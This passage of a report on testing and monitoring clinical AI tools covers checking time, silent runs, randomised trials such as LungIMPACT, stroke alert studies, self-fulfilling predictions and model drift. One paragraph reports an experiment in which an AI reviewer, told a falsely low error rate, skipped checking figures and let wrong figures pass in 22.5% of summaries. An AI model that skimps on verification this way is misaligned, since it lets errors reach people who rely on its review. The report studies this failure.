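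| Error rate of the drafts | Best checking time | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0.5% |

Cutting the error rate from 30% to 1% saves 17 minutes of checking per draft but lets through just as many errors (last column), because a sensible checker uses the improvement to go faster. More accurate drafts reduce the final errors only once they are so good that checking is no longer worth the time. Making errors easier to find, which lowers *k*, reduces the final errors straight away. A scribe could do this by linking each sentence of a note to the moment in the recording it came from.

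If the drafts are wrong 10% of the time but the person believes it is 1%, they check each draft for less than a minute instead of 12.3. They also make fewer repairs, so they save about 12 minutes per draft in total. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes each, those extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft, so over-trust loses about 34 minutes overall. The clinician's time log records the 12 minutes saved, but somebody else loses the 46, often months later. Too much suspicion wastes much less time, only about 7 minutes per draft when a person believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is.

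Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed short financial summaries by another AI model. The reviewer could look up the sources of the nine figures in each summary. In 40 summaries with a true error rate of 30%, it looked up about 7 fewer figures per summary when told that the rate was 3%. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the summaries, compared with none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. Contrary to one prediction, the reviewer did not check gradually fewer figures as the stated error rate fell. In 96% of reviews it checked either all of them or none.

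Clinicians differ from this reviewer in many ways, and the model omits factors that matter in medicine. It assumes at most one important error per draft and no false alarms, but the radiologist in the 1,000-scan example raises 47.5 false alarms. It also measures the harm of an error in minutes of staff time, and the harm of a late cancer diagnosis can't be converted into minutes.

A calculation can still show what a decision implies. Suppose a radiologist takes a minute on average to check a chest X-ray, and 1 in 400 of the X-rays that software clears shows a disease it missed, as in the NHS silent trial. Checking the cleared X-rays then takes about 400 minutes, or just under seven hours, for each missed disease found. Finding almost any missed lung cancer would justify that time, so the calculation favours keeping a human reader. A department with a month's backlog might reasonably decide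 otherwise if spending the same time on X-rays that the software had flagged would bring more cancers to treatment sooner.

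## Test the system in the working clinic

Estimates of flags, waiting times and checking times all depend on guesses about how staff will respond to a model. A hospital can replace these guesses with measurements in three stages: a silent run, a few weeks of live use by a small group, and a randomised comparison. Each stage is more expensive and riskier than the one before. The first two can reveal faults that could cause a large trial to find no effect, such as a third of the alerts going to a phone nobody checks.

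### A silent run

In a silent run, the software analyses each new case as it arrives, but staff do not see the output, so patients run no risk. The NHS test of software that clears normal X-rays worked this way, and so did the test of Epic's second sepsis model near Boston. The hospital can measure how many cases the software flags per day, its sensitivity on local patients, the delay before each flag appears, and the share of cases it fails to process.

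That share can be substantial. *CATalyze-AI* (Olive-Gadea, Rizzo and colleagues, 2026) tested stroke software at two Catalan hospitals. The software returned an error on the plain head scans of 5 of the 136 patients analysed, and the scans of another 5 eligible patients never reached it. So about 7% of the patients could not have benefited from the software's reading of that scan, however accurate it was.

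A silent run also gives an upper limit on the time the flags could save. For each scan the software correctly flags, the hospital subtracts the time the flag appeared from the time a radiologist opened the scan. If the radiologist had already opened it, the saving is zero. Suppose the software flags 40 bleeds in a month. Radiologists had opened 16 of them before the flag appeared, and the other 24 waited another 35 minutes on average. The flags could have saved at most 24 × 35 / 40 = 21 minutes per flagged bleed. If the limit were only 3 minutes, the hospital could decide against buying the software without further testing.

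The number of diseased cases should determine how long the run lasts. A clinic with 200 scans a day, 10 of them diseased, collects 280 diseased scans in four weeks, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about 3.5 percentage points. If only 2 scans a day are diseased, the margin after four weeks is about 8 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good product from a mediocre one.

Silent runs tend to make software look better than it would in clinical use. The 21-minute figure is based on the assumption that a radiologist opens every flagged scan immediately. Radiologists don't see the flags during a silent run, so they don't have to dismiss false positives and can't rely too heavily on the software. As in the NHS test, the results also leave out diseases that both the radiologist and the software miss.

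### A short live period

Next, one team or shift uses the output for a few weeks. The aim is to find faults that appear only when people act on the flags, such as alerts that reach off-duty staff or two radiologists opening the same flagged scan. The trial also lets staff learn the system before anyone measures its effect.

The length of the learning period varies a lot. Researchers in a Houston trial of stroke alerts, described below, allowed two weeks after the vendor's representatives had spent two days training staff at each hospital. The Catalan researchers left the first four months out of their analysis. A hospital should set the length beforehand, because otherwise it will be tempted to count any disappointing month as part of the learning period.

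A live period is a poor guide to benefit because it includes few patients, the first users are often volunteers, and the vendor is usually on hand to fix problems. Staff opinions are not much more reliable. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, interviewed 16 radiology staff in Glasgow before their hospitals introduced software that prioritises chest X-rays, and 14 of them again at least five months afterwards. Staff believed that patients with suspicious X-rays were now reaching CT within a few days, and most reported little or no effect on their workload.

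Three radiologists who regularly read chest X-rays disagreed, saying the software slowed them down because it flagged so much that they had to question it each time. One thought this might mean reporting 1,400 X-rays a week instead of 1,500. As in the earlier example of nodule marks, a slowdown this small can greatly lengthen the queue in a busy department. A hospital should therefore time its heaviest users separately and look for people who have stopped using the software. Some Glasgow staff refused to interact with it, and only one of them agreed to an interview.

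### Randomising patients, days or sites

Unlike the first two stages, a randomised comparison shows what would have happened without the software, because chance decides which cases get it. The hospital has to choose what to randomise.

Randomising individual patients gives the most evidence per patient, and the MASAI breast screening trial did this. But on a shared worklist, flagging one patient's scan delays others. In the one-radiologist example, putting every flagged scan first cuts the average wait of diseased patients from 40 minutes to about 4, a reduction of 36. If a trial did this for a random half of patients, diseased patients would wait about 3 minutes in the AI group and 44 in the control group. The trial would report a reduction of 41 minutes, partly because moving the AI group's flagged scans ahead makes the control group wait longer.

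Randomising whole days reduces this problem but does not remove it if the backlog lasts longer than a day. An unflagged scan from Monday may still be in the queue on Tuesday, when Tuesday's flagged scans go ahead of it. Randomising hospitals avoids the shared queue, but few projects have enough hospitals for randomisation to balance the differences between them.

In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the software and switches it on at a different date, in random order, so researchers can compare each hospital with its own past and with hospitals that have not yet switched. The months with the software are later on average than the months without it, so the analysis has to adjust for calendar time.

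The review *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways* recommends testing worklists and alerts in stepped-wedge trials or other trials that randomise groups. Once a department turns on an alert, its effects are hard to confine to particular clinicians or shifts. The review also advises adjusting for other factors that affect delays, such as time of day, crowding in the emergency department and scanner breakdowns.

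Trials that randomise groups need more patients, because patients in the same group resemble each other. On a busy day, everybody waits longer. If each day or site contributes *m* patients, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two patients in the same group, the trial needs this many times as many patients:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 patients a day and a correlation of 0.05 between patients seen on the same day, the design effect is 1.95, so the trial must be about twice as large as one that randomizes patients individually. The cost may still be modest, because the software is already running and the hospital only has to switch its flags on and off following a random list.

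### LungIMPACT

The LungIMPACT trial, reported by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested whether AI flags would speed up the diagnosis of lung cancer in patients whose general practitioners had sent them for a chest X-ray. The trial ran at five English NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024, and the analysis covered 93,326 X-rays.

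The commercial product qXR analysed each X-ray at every trust. The researchers randomly divided weekdays at each trust into priority days and ordinary days. On priority days only, the software notified the reporting worklist of any X-ray it identified as possibly abnormal, so that staff could report it at once. On all days, the radiologist or reporting radiographer saw the software's marks when reading the image.

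| Median time from X-ray to | Ordinary days | Priority days | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83 to 0.87) |
| Any later CT | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02) |
| CT, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.10) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83 to 1.16) |
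| Start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) |

The ratios compare geometric means, which are less distorted by a few very long waits than ordinary averages are. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Reports came about 13 hours sooner, but nothing later in the pathway changed measurably, and the stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ.

A trial can also find nothing because it is too small. This one diagnosed 558 lung cancers, and the researchers had planned for enough to detect a 10-day improvement in time to diagnosis. The confidence interval runs from about 8 days faster to about 7 days slower, so it rules out a gain of that size. It does not rule out a gain of a few days, but the 13 hours saved on the report are only about 1% of the 46 days to diagnosis. Even if every saved hour had reached the patient, no trial of this size would have noticed. (The analysis also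 treated patients as independent although the trial randomised days, so its intervals are probably slightly too narrow.)

The software had marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 patients with cancer, about 90%, so its sensitivity was not the problem. Woznitza and colleagues think the reports came too late to change what happened next, because the trusts had limited capacity to report immediately and to arrange the next tests. The national median in April 2025 was 2 days for the report of an X-ray from general practice and 15 days for a chest CT. The invented 47-day pathway used the same figures, and there a faster report only lengthened the queue for the scanner.

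England's recommended pathway calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. In the trial, only 477 of 13,347 CTs took place within 72 hours. Of these, 241 followed X-rays on priority days and 236 followed X-rays on ordinary days. Same-day CTs followed 88 X-rays on priority days and 84 on ordinary days.

Prioritization may have had an effect that does not appear in the medians. Of the patients X-rayed on priority days, 3.4% had a CT within 14 days, compared with 3.0% on ordinary days. If patients were independent, chance would rarely produce a difference this large among some 87,000 people. But the researchers did not plan this comparison, and patients X-rayed on the same day are not independent. Even if the extra CTs were real, they did not lead to more cancer diagnoses, since the researchers found 269 cancers on priority days and 289 on ordinary days.

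The trial tested only the effect of changing the reading order, because reporters saw the software's marks on both kinds of day. It therefore does not show whether a hospital with the software diagnoses cancer sooner than one without it. Woznitza and colleagues doubt that such a comparison would show a meaningful difference in the time to CT, but their data cannot settle the question.

Unrelated CTs also diluted one of the two main outcomes, time to CT. Many patients had a scan weeks later for another reason, which is why the median time to CT was longer than the median time to a cancer diagnosis. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with only the CTs done within 14 days and once with only those that the X-ray report had requested. Neither analysis showed a difference. They concluded that hospitals using chest X-ray software in this setting should not pay for worklist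 prioritisation.

### What the disagreements turned up

LungIMPACT also compared the software's findings with the final report on every X-ray. The two disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experienced local radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these. They skipped the other 1,756 because they had capped the number of reviews for common, less serious findings.

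The reviewers recommended some action in 4,994 cases, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but that total includes the 1,756 cases nobody reviewed.) Most involved incidental findings for the patient's general practitioner to follow up. In 1,231 cases, about one for every 22 reviews, the reviewers recommended a CT for suspected lung cancer or a nodule, and 284 cancers were later diagnosed in that group.

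The reviews should not be credited with finding 284 cancers, because an X-ray went to review if the software and the report differed on any finding, such as the size of the heart, even when both had recorded the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error.

The software might have helped most with 53 patients whose X-rays it marked as abnormal but whose reports were normal. They waited a median of 106 days for their cancer diagnosis, compared with 38 days for patients whose reports also noted an abnormality. Moving an X-ray up the queue doesn't help a patient whose report then comes back normal. Some of the marks may have had nothing to do with the cancer. Still, Woznitza and colleagues think these patients deserve a closer look, perhaps by combining the software's findings with their general risk of lung cancer.

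### Reporting the X-ray while the patient waits

An earlier trial, which shared some researchers with LungIMPACT, found a large effect without any AI. Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, studied 8,682 X-rays at one London hospital. They randomised half-day sessions. In some, a specially trained radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left the department, and patients with a suspicious X-ray could have a CT the same day. In the others, radiographers reported within 24 hours.

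| | Immediate radiographer reporting | AI prioritisation (LungIMPACT) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to report | 1 hour → 0 hours | 47 hours → 34 hours |
| Next step | Same-day CT offered | As before |
| Median time to diagnosis | 63 days → 32 days | 46 days → 44 days |
| Cancers diagnosed | 49 | 558 |

Immediate reporting saved only about an hour on the report, yet patients were diagnosed a month sooner. That hour alone cannot explain the difference. The more likely cause is quicker access to CT, which the researchers also credit. Radiographers could request the scan themselves, the hospital offered it on the spot, and 15 of the 49 patients with cancer had one the same day.

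The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers expected a difference of 11 days and found 31, and small trials that reach statistical significance often overestimate the effect. A neighbouring hospital with standard reporting also had a median of 63 days to diagnosis, which supports the control figure, but it diagnosed only 11 cancers that year. The researchers did not report whether the same-day scans made other patients wait longer for CT, and a hospital adopting this approach should measure that.

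Woznitza and colleagues considered requiring immediate review of every flagged X-ray in LungIMPACT, but decided against it because any gain might then have come from the new pathway rather than the AI. A hospital does not need to separate the two effects. They advise hospitals to follow each flag with an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a prepared set of further tests.

### Alerts for strokes and brain bleeds

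Stroke care already has such a response. Specialist hospitals keep a team on call to remove clots from large arteries in the brain through a catheter, a treatment called thrombectomy. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial at four such hospitals in the Houston area.

All four hospitals sent scans to the software from the start of the trial, with the alerts turned off. They then turned the alerts on one at a time, on planned dates six weeks apart. The researchers chose the order at random, except that the academic hospital went last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare. The software took less than five minutes on average and sent an alert to the whole treating team's phones. The team could view the images and message each other in the same app.

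The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. The median time from arrival to the start of treatment fell from 100 minutes to 88. After adjustment, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). Adjusting for calendar time as well gave a similar reduction, with a wider interval of half a minute to 22 minutes. Treatment times barely changed within the months before the alerts began or within the months after, so a general trend probably doesn't explain the improvement.

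Patients' recovery did not clearly improve. After 90 days, 42% of patients treated with the alerts were independent, compared with 32% before, but the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had an interval from 0.42 to 4.0. The pooled stroke data quoted earlier suggest that treatment 11 minutes sooner would leave roughly 3 more patients in 100 independent. A trial would need about 4,000 patients per group to detect that difference.

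However, deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than 11 minutes could plausibly explain. Patients treated after the switch had somewhat less brain damage on their first scan, and fewer had a blocked internal carotid artery. Such imbalances are hard to avoid with only four hospitals. When a hospital sees a large change in an outcome it did not expect to change, it should check whether its comparison is sound before crediting the software.

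The alerts may have worked because they reached everyone at once, so the anaesthetist and the catheter team could start preparing while the radiologist was still reading. Staff may also have hurried because colleagues could now see how long they took. The trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the messaging app. The trial also excluded patients transferred from other hospitals and patients who did not have a thrombectomy, so it did not measure the time the team lost to false alerts.

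Later studies of stroke software have mostly compared one period with another. The Catalan study described above followed patients transferred to a larger hospital for possible thrombectomy. *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* (Karlsson, Cadeborn and colleagues, 2026) compared the year before seven Swedish hospitals introduced another product with the two years after.

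| Study | Design | Patients | Time measured | Adjusted change | Disability at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues | Stepped wedge | 243 | Arrival to treatment | −11 min | No clear difference |
| Olive-Gadea and colleagues | Before and after | 265 | First hospital's door to treatment | −31 min | No difference |
| Karlsson and colleagues | Before and after | 970 | First scan to treatment | −12 min | No significant difference |

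The Catalan researchers' main measure was the time from arrival to the transfer request, the decision the software was meant to speed up. That time did not change significantly, but patients were treated about half an hour sooner, probably because more of them had a CT angiogram at the first hospital and fewer then needed another scan at the second. The share who had an angiogram at the first hospital rose from 28% before the software to 81% afterwards. The researchers had instead hoped that the software would make some angiograms unnecessary.

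Karlsson and colleagues found that one step the software performs itself, producing maps of blood flow in the brain, became only about a minute faster. The other 11 minutes saved must have come from later steps. Neurologists may have decided sooner because they could view the images on their phones, or something else may have changed. Nearly all of the gain was at the smaller hospitals that refer patients onwards. The specialist hospital had a significant gain only in working hours.

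The evidence is less encouraging for bleeding inside the skull. The shorter hospital stays mentioned in the opening section came from a before-and-after comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*, a 2026 review, contrasts the Houston trial with a prospective study by Savage and colleagues, in which AI triage of head scans did not shorten the time to the radiologist's report. One difference is that the Houston alert brought together a team for a specific treatment, whereas a worklist flag only prompts a radiologist to read a scan sooner.

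### Before-and-after comparisons

Most hospitals judge a new system by comparing the months before it with the months after, because this needs no planning. Suppose a stroke service gets half a minute faster every month through ordinary training. Its average time in the year after any date will then be 6 minutes shorter than in the year before. If the hospital installed useless software on that date, it would measure a 6-minute benefit, and with enough patients the result would be statistically significant.

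Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke*, report faster treatment at one US hospital after it introduced stroke software in July 2020. They compared the two years before that date with the two years after, so the pandemic fell mostly in the second period. One of the researchers worked for the software's vendor. The software may have sped up treatment, but the design can't separate its effect from other changes over those four years.

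Adding hospitals without the software improves the comparison. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that thrombectomy rates doubled, from 2.3% to 4.6% of stroke patients, at 26 hospitals that introduced the software. Wilkinson (2025), in *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*, adds that the rate also rose at hospitals without it, from 1.6% to 2.6%. If the 26 hospitals would otherwise have improved by the same proportion as the others, the software accounts for 0.9 points of their 2.3-point rise. If they would have improved by the same number of percentage points, it accounts for 1.3. Either effect is still worthwhile, but it is only about half of the full rise.

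Patients whose scans the software analysed were also 57% more likely to have a thrombectomy than patients whose scans it did not analyse. This is weaker evidence, because doctors may have used the software mainly for patients they already thought were candidates. The same problem affects the 64-minute fall in the time smaller hospitals took to transfer patients.

Separating a system's effect from those of other changes made at the same time can be even harder. LungIMPACT's researchers discuss two British evaluations of AI for chest X-rays that had this problem. In a Scottish evaluation with 68 lung cancers, the mean time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51, and costs rose by £3.59 per X-ray. But the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a "pathway navigator" to guide patients through the process. In the other evaluation, at a single NHS trust, the time from X-ray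 to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after the trust introduced AI and extensively redesigned its pathway. Both teams acknowledged that they could not credit the AI with the gain.

LungIMPACT kept the existing pathway and found no gain from AI prioritisation, whereas the radiographer trial changed the pathway without AI and found a large gain. This suggests that most of the improvement in the two evaluations came from the pathway redesign. If so, a hospital that wants shorter waits could get most of the benefit by hiring the navigator without buying the software.

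### Two AI tools at once

In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested two AI tools together at a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists first reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival without AI. After a four-week gap, they reported the same X-rays again, this time with AI setting the order and drafting the reports. Mean turnaround time fell 91%, from 876 minutes to 82.

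The researchers measured turnaround from the moment a radiologist began a reading session, so, as they note, that figure is not how long a patient waited. If the eight radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each read about 130. At two or three minutes per X-ray, the average report in an uninterrupted session would be ready within about two to three hours, not 14.6. In the first round, the radiologists read X-rays as they came in during routine work, so the measured time probably included waiting for new ones or doing other jobs. In the second round, they worked through a saved set.

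The order in which X-rays were read explains little of the drop in turnaround time. Turnaround fell by 94% for X-rays that the software classed as critical and by 89% for normal ones, which triage alone would have delayed.

The time from opening an X-ray to finishing the report is a better measure of the drafting tool, and its median fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Even this drop may overstate the tool's benefit, because every radiologist used AI in the second round, so the drop includes any benefit from having seen the X-rays before. A different computer system also recorded the times. The median for normal X-rays was 12 seconds, which could mean an efficient check or hardly any check. The study did not test whether the reports were as accurate, but radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of cases, so they were not simply accepting everything.

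A hospital that wants both tools can test them in one trial by randomly assigning each day to neither tool, triage only, drafting only, or both. Comparing days with triage to days without it gives the effect of triage, and comparing the same days by whether drafting was used gives the effect of drafting. The trial needs only slightly more days than a test of one tool, unless each tool changes how well the other works.

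### The Glasgow trial

Woznitza and colleagues know of only one other randomised study of AI prioritisation for chest X-rays, a stepped-wedge trial in Glasgow called RADICAL. Its nine hospitals introduced the software in three groups, two months apart. According to the University of Glasgow's *The RADICAL Study*, the trial has evaluated 87,000 X-rays, and four of its six planned papers are still being written. It has published its protocol and the staff interviews described above, but has not yet reported its effect on the time to CT.

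The Glasgow trial uses the same software as LungIMPACT but changes what happens after a suspicious X-ray. Normally, a patient's general practitioner receives the report and then requests the CT. In Glasgow, hospital staff could phone these patients directly and book the scan, aiming to do it within 72 hours. Some administrators objected that giving such news was not their job, and a few patients rang the hospital in alarm until general practitioners began warning them that a call might come. The trial will be the first randomised test in lung cancer of a software flag combined with a faster next step. If patients reach CT sooner, it will not show whether the software or the phone call was responsible.

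## Monitor the system after it goes live

A trial tests a system for a limited time, and the patients, staff and software all change afterwards. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that even the four-site test of Epic's second sepsis model used data from just after each site had installed it. Its results are therefore a baseline for later ones. Recalculating a model's accuracy every few months is the obvious way to monitor it, but this can mislead when the model predicts something that doctors can prevent. Accuracy can then fall because the system is working, or hold steady while the system harms patients.

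### When good treatment lowers measured accuracy

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without early treatment, 40 of them would, as would 10 patients the model misses. When staff start acting on the flags, early treatment prevents 20 of the 40 deteriorations.

| | Nobody acts on the flags | Staff treat flagged patients early |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
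| Missed patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Measured positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% (40 of 50) | 67% (20 of 30) |
| All deteriorations | 50 | 30 |

Both accuracy figures are worse, even though the model has not changed and the hospital has prevented 20 emergencies. If treatment had prevented all 40, both figures would be zero.

Alerts that prevent the outcome they predict could explain some poor results in published studies. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) mentions the Michigan test of the first Epic Sepsis Model as a possible case. Prevention can't explain much of that result, because the alerts would have had to prevent sepsis in about 6,000 of the 6,971 flagged patients to hide a true sensitivity of 80%.

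The problem mainly affects models that predict future events, such as sepsis, cardiac arrest or readmission. A triage model for head scans looks for a bleed that is already there, and reading the scan sooner doesn't remove it. But a radiologist who relies too much on the model's flags may write reports that agree with them even when the flags are wrong. If the hospital then checks the model against those reports, the model will look more accurate than it is.

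Retraining on recent patients, the usual remedy for falling accuracy, can make matters worse. In the example, a retrained model would estimate a 20% risk for patients like the 100, because the records include only what happened after early treatment. If the alert threshold is 30%, the model would stop flagging them. Staff would then stop treating them early, and 40% would deteriorate again.

In a simulation using 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, retraining a model that staff already used could degrade it further (OR Manager, 2023). One model can also distort the data used to train another. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a scenario in which a hospital uses a model for kidney injury and then builds one for mortality. If doctors use the first model to prevent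 some kidney injuries, fewer of those patients die, and the second model learns from records that the first has already changed.

### When harm leaves accuracy intact

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe the opposite case, where a model's prediction comes true because doctors act on it. A cancer centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because the side effects are unpleasant. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is withholding it from the patients it would help.

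As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When the centre treated everyone, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survived six months. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the first group survive. The second group still has 60 survivors, because radiotherapy did not help them. Twenty more patients have died, but the AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because tumour growth now separates survivors from non-survivors better.

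Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting, where the treatment, the outcome and the patient feature that the model uses each have only two values. They make three assumptions:

- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one.
- With the model, doctors treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and this splits the patients into a treated and an untreated group.
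- The mix of patients stays the same.

If the treatment raises the chance of the predicted outcome in both groups, the AUC cannot fall. The new policy is harmful if the patients who lost the treatment would have benefited from it. Both results hold however accurate the model was on old data, so a high AUC before installation does not rule out harm. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

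A change in AUC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on what doctors did before and whom they now treat:

| Before the model, doctors treated | Doctors now treat only | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | High-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

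The early treatment example belongs in the first row of the table and the radiotherapy example in the last. Few hospitals meet the assumptions exactly, because doctors were usually treating some patients already and the mix of patients keeps changing. The table is therefore a reason not to judge a model by its AUC, but using the table to test for harm would be risky.

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risks, is more informative. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on old data and stays so once doctors use it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference. A useful model should therefore lose calibration, but the direction of the gap matters. Among the flagged patients, the model predicted that 40% would deteriorate and 20% did, which is good. Among those with fast-growing tumours, it predicted that 40% would survive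 and 20% did, which is a reason to stop using it. A change in the patients could produce either gap, so a hospital needs a comparison group to be sure that the model caused it.

### Keeping a comparison group

A hospital can get a comparison group by hiding a random share of the flags from staff. Suppose the model flags 1,000 patients in a year and the software hides 100 of those flags. If 40% of the patients with hidden flags deteriorate and 20% of the other flagged patients do, the model's actual positive predictive value is about 40%, and acting on the flags prevents deterioration in about 20 patients per 100. The 95% confidence interval for that benefit is about 10 to 30 patients per 100.

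Hiding flags is easy to defend while nobody knows whether they help, but much harder once there is evidence that they do. At that point, a hospital could hide flags only for patients just above the threshold, whose benefit is least certain. The result would apply only to those patients, but it would show whether the threshold should move.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to randomise clinicians, giving only some of them access to the model, and to compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. This comparison also measures harm from a model that leads doctors to withhold treatment. Comparing outcomes before and after installation gives weaker evidence, for the same reasons as in any before-and-after study.

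If randomising is impossible, a statistician can try to estimate what would have happened under each choice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's risk with and without the treatment, since ordinary models predict risk under whatever care patients happened to receive. These estimates are reliable only if the records contain the main reasons doctors treated some patients and not others, and often they don't. At a minimum, the hospital should record whether staff saw each prediction and what they did next. Otherwise, no analysis can separate the model's errors from the effects of treatment.

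### How much accuracy models lose over time

Researchers call a change in a model's performance over time "drift". *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of it. It examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate the chance that a patient will go into hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla and colleagues took each patient's last score of the year, for more than 5 million veterans a year, and checked whether the patient had gone into hospital or died by the following March. They counted the top 10% of scores as flags.

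| | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who went into hospital or died | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |

The change amounted to 18,288 more false positives. But most of the fall in predictive value came from the outcome becoming rarer. With the sensitivity and false positive rate of 2016, the lower prevalence alone would have cut the predictive value to about 14.9%. Part of the drop in prevalence may reflect veterans who avoided hospitals during the pandemic despite being as ill as before. The extra false positives also affected palliative care, where the share of false positives among high-risk patients who received it rose from 61% to 69%, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*.

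Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. Some large falls in accuracy have coincided with specific events. In one study of a sepsis model at Beth Israel Deaconess, the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.60 on later patients. The American Council on Science and Health attributes part of the fall to US hospitals' switch to a new set of diagnostic codes in 2015. Removing the new codes restored the accuracy. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (2022) also attributes the fall to the acquisition of several hospitals, which brought in more suburban patients. ACP Internist reports that sepsis alerts changed so much during the first wave of COVID-19 that one hospital temporarily switched them off.

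Several models held up well when researchers tested them on later patients. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, the AUCs of models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two hospitals barely changed between 2018 and 2021, although their calibration shifted. The researchers scored patients at the end of the hospital stay, which is easier than predicting these conditions early enough to warn staff. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong hospitals, a mortality model trained on patients from 2008 had an AUC of 0.85 on patients from 2018. The best of the newer versions reached 0.88.

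A model can become less useful while its AUC stays steady. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Its AUC was 0.860 on the patients used to build it and averaged 0.875 over the next six years, but the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The model could still rank patients well, which is what AUC measures, while getting wrong the total that a bed manager needs. Retraining raised the AUC to about 0.89, and retraining every three months was no better than every six.

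Apparent drift can also come from how the hospital measures accuracy. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, one model had an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. If a hospital opened more intensive care beds, its overall AUC would fall even if the AUC within each unit stayed the same.

Hospitals should not plan around the widely repeated claim that the accuracy of sepsis models fell by nearly 20% between 2023 and 2026, because it is doubtful. Intelligibberish's blog post *Stanford-Harvard Report Finds Clinical AI Isn't Living Up to the Hype* attributes the figure to the 2026 State of Clinical AI report, while AI CERTs' *Diagnostic AI Audit Raises Patient Safety Stakes* gives the dates as 2023 to 2025. Neither explains which models or hospitals the figure covers, or whether "accuracy" means AUC,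 predictive value or something else. Stanford's own summary of the report, *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), does not include the finding. The report came out in January 2026 and reviewed studies published in 2025, so it could hardly have measured a decline up to 2026.

### What to measure, and how often

Monitoring needs a few measures of the model and more of the clinic around it. The right interval depends on how quickly a measure can change and how many cases it takes to notice. This schedule would suit a hospital with a triage model, and most of it applies to other tools:

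| Measure | How to calculate it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | Count in the software's log | Daily, automatically |
| Share of flags acted on | Flags followed by the agreed action within a set time, divided by all flags | Weekly |
| Time from flag to action | Median and 90th percentile | Weekly |
| Waiting time of unflagged patients | Median and 90th percentile, by shift | Weekly |
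| Traffic intensity | Arrivals per hour × hours per case ÷ staff on duty, by shift | Monthly, and when the rota changes |
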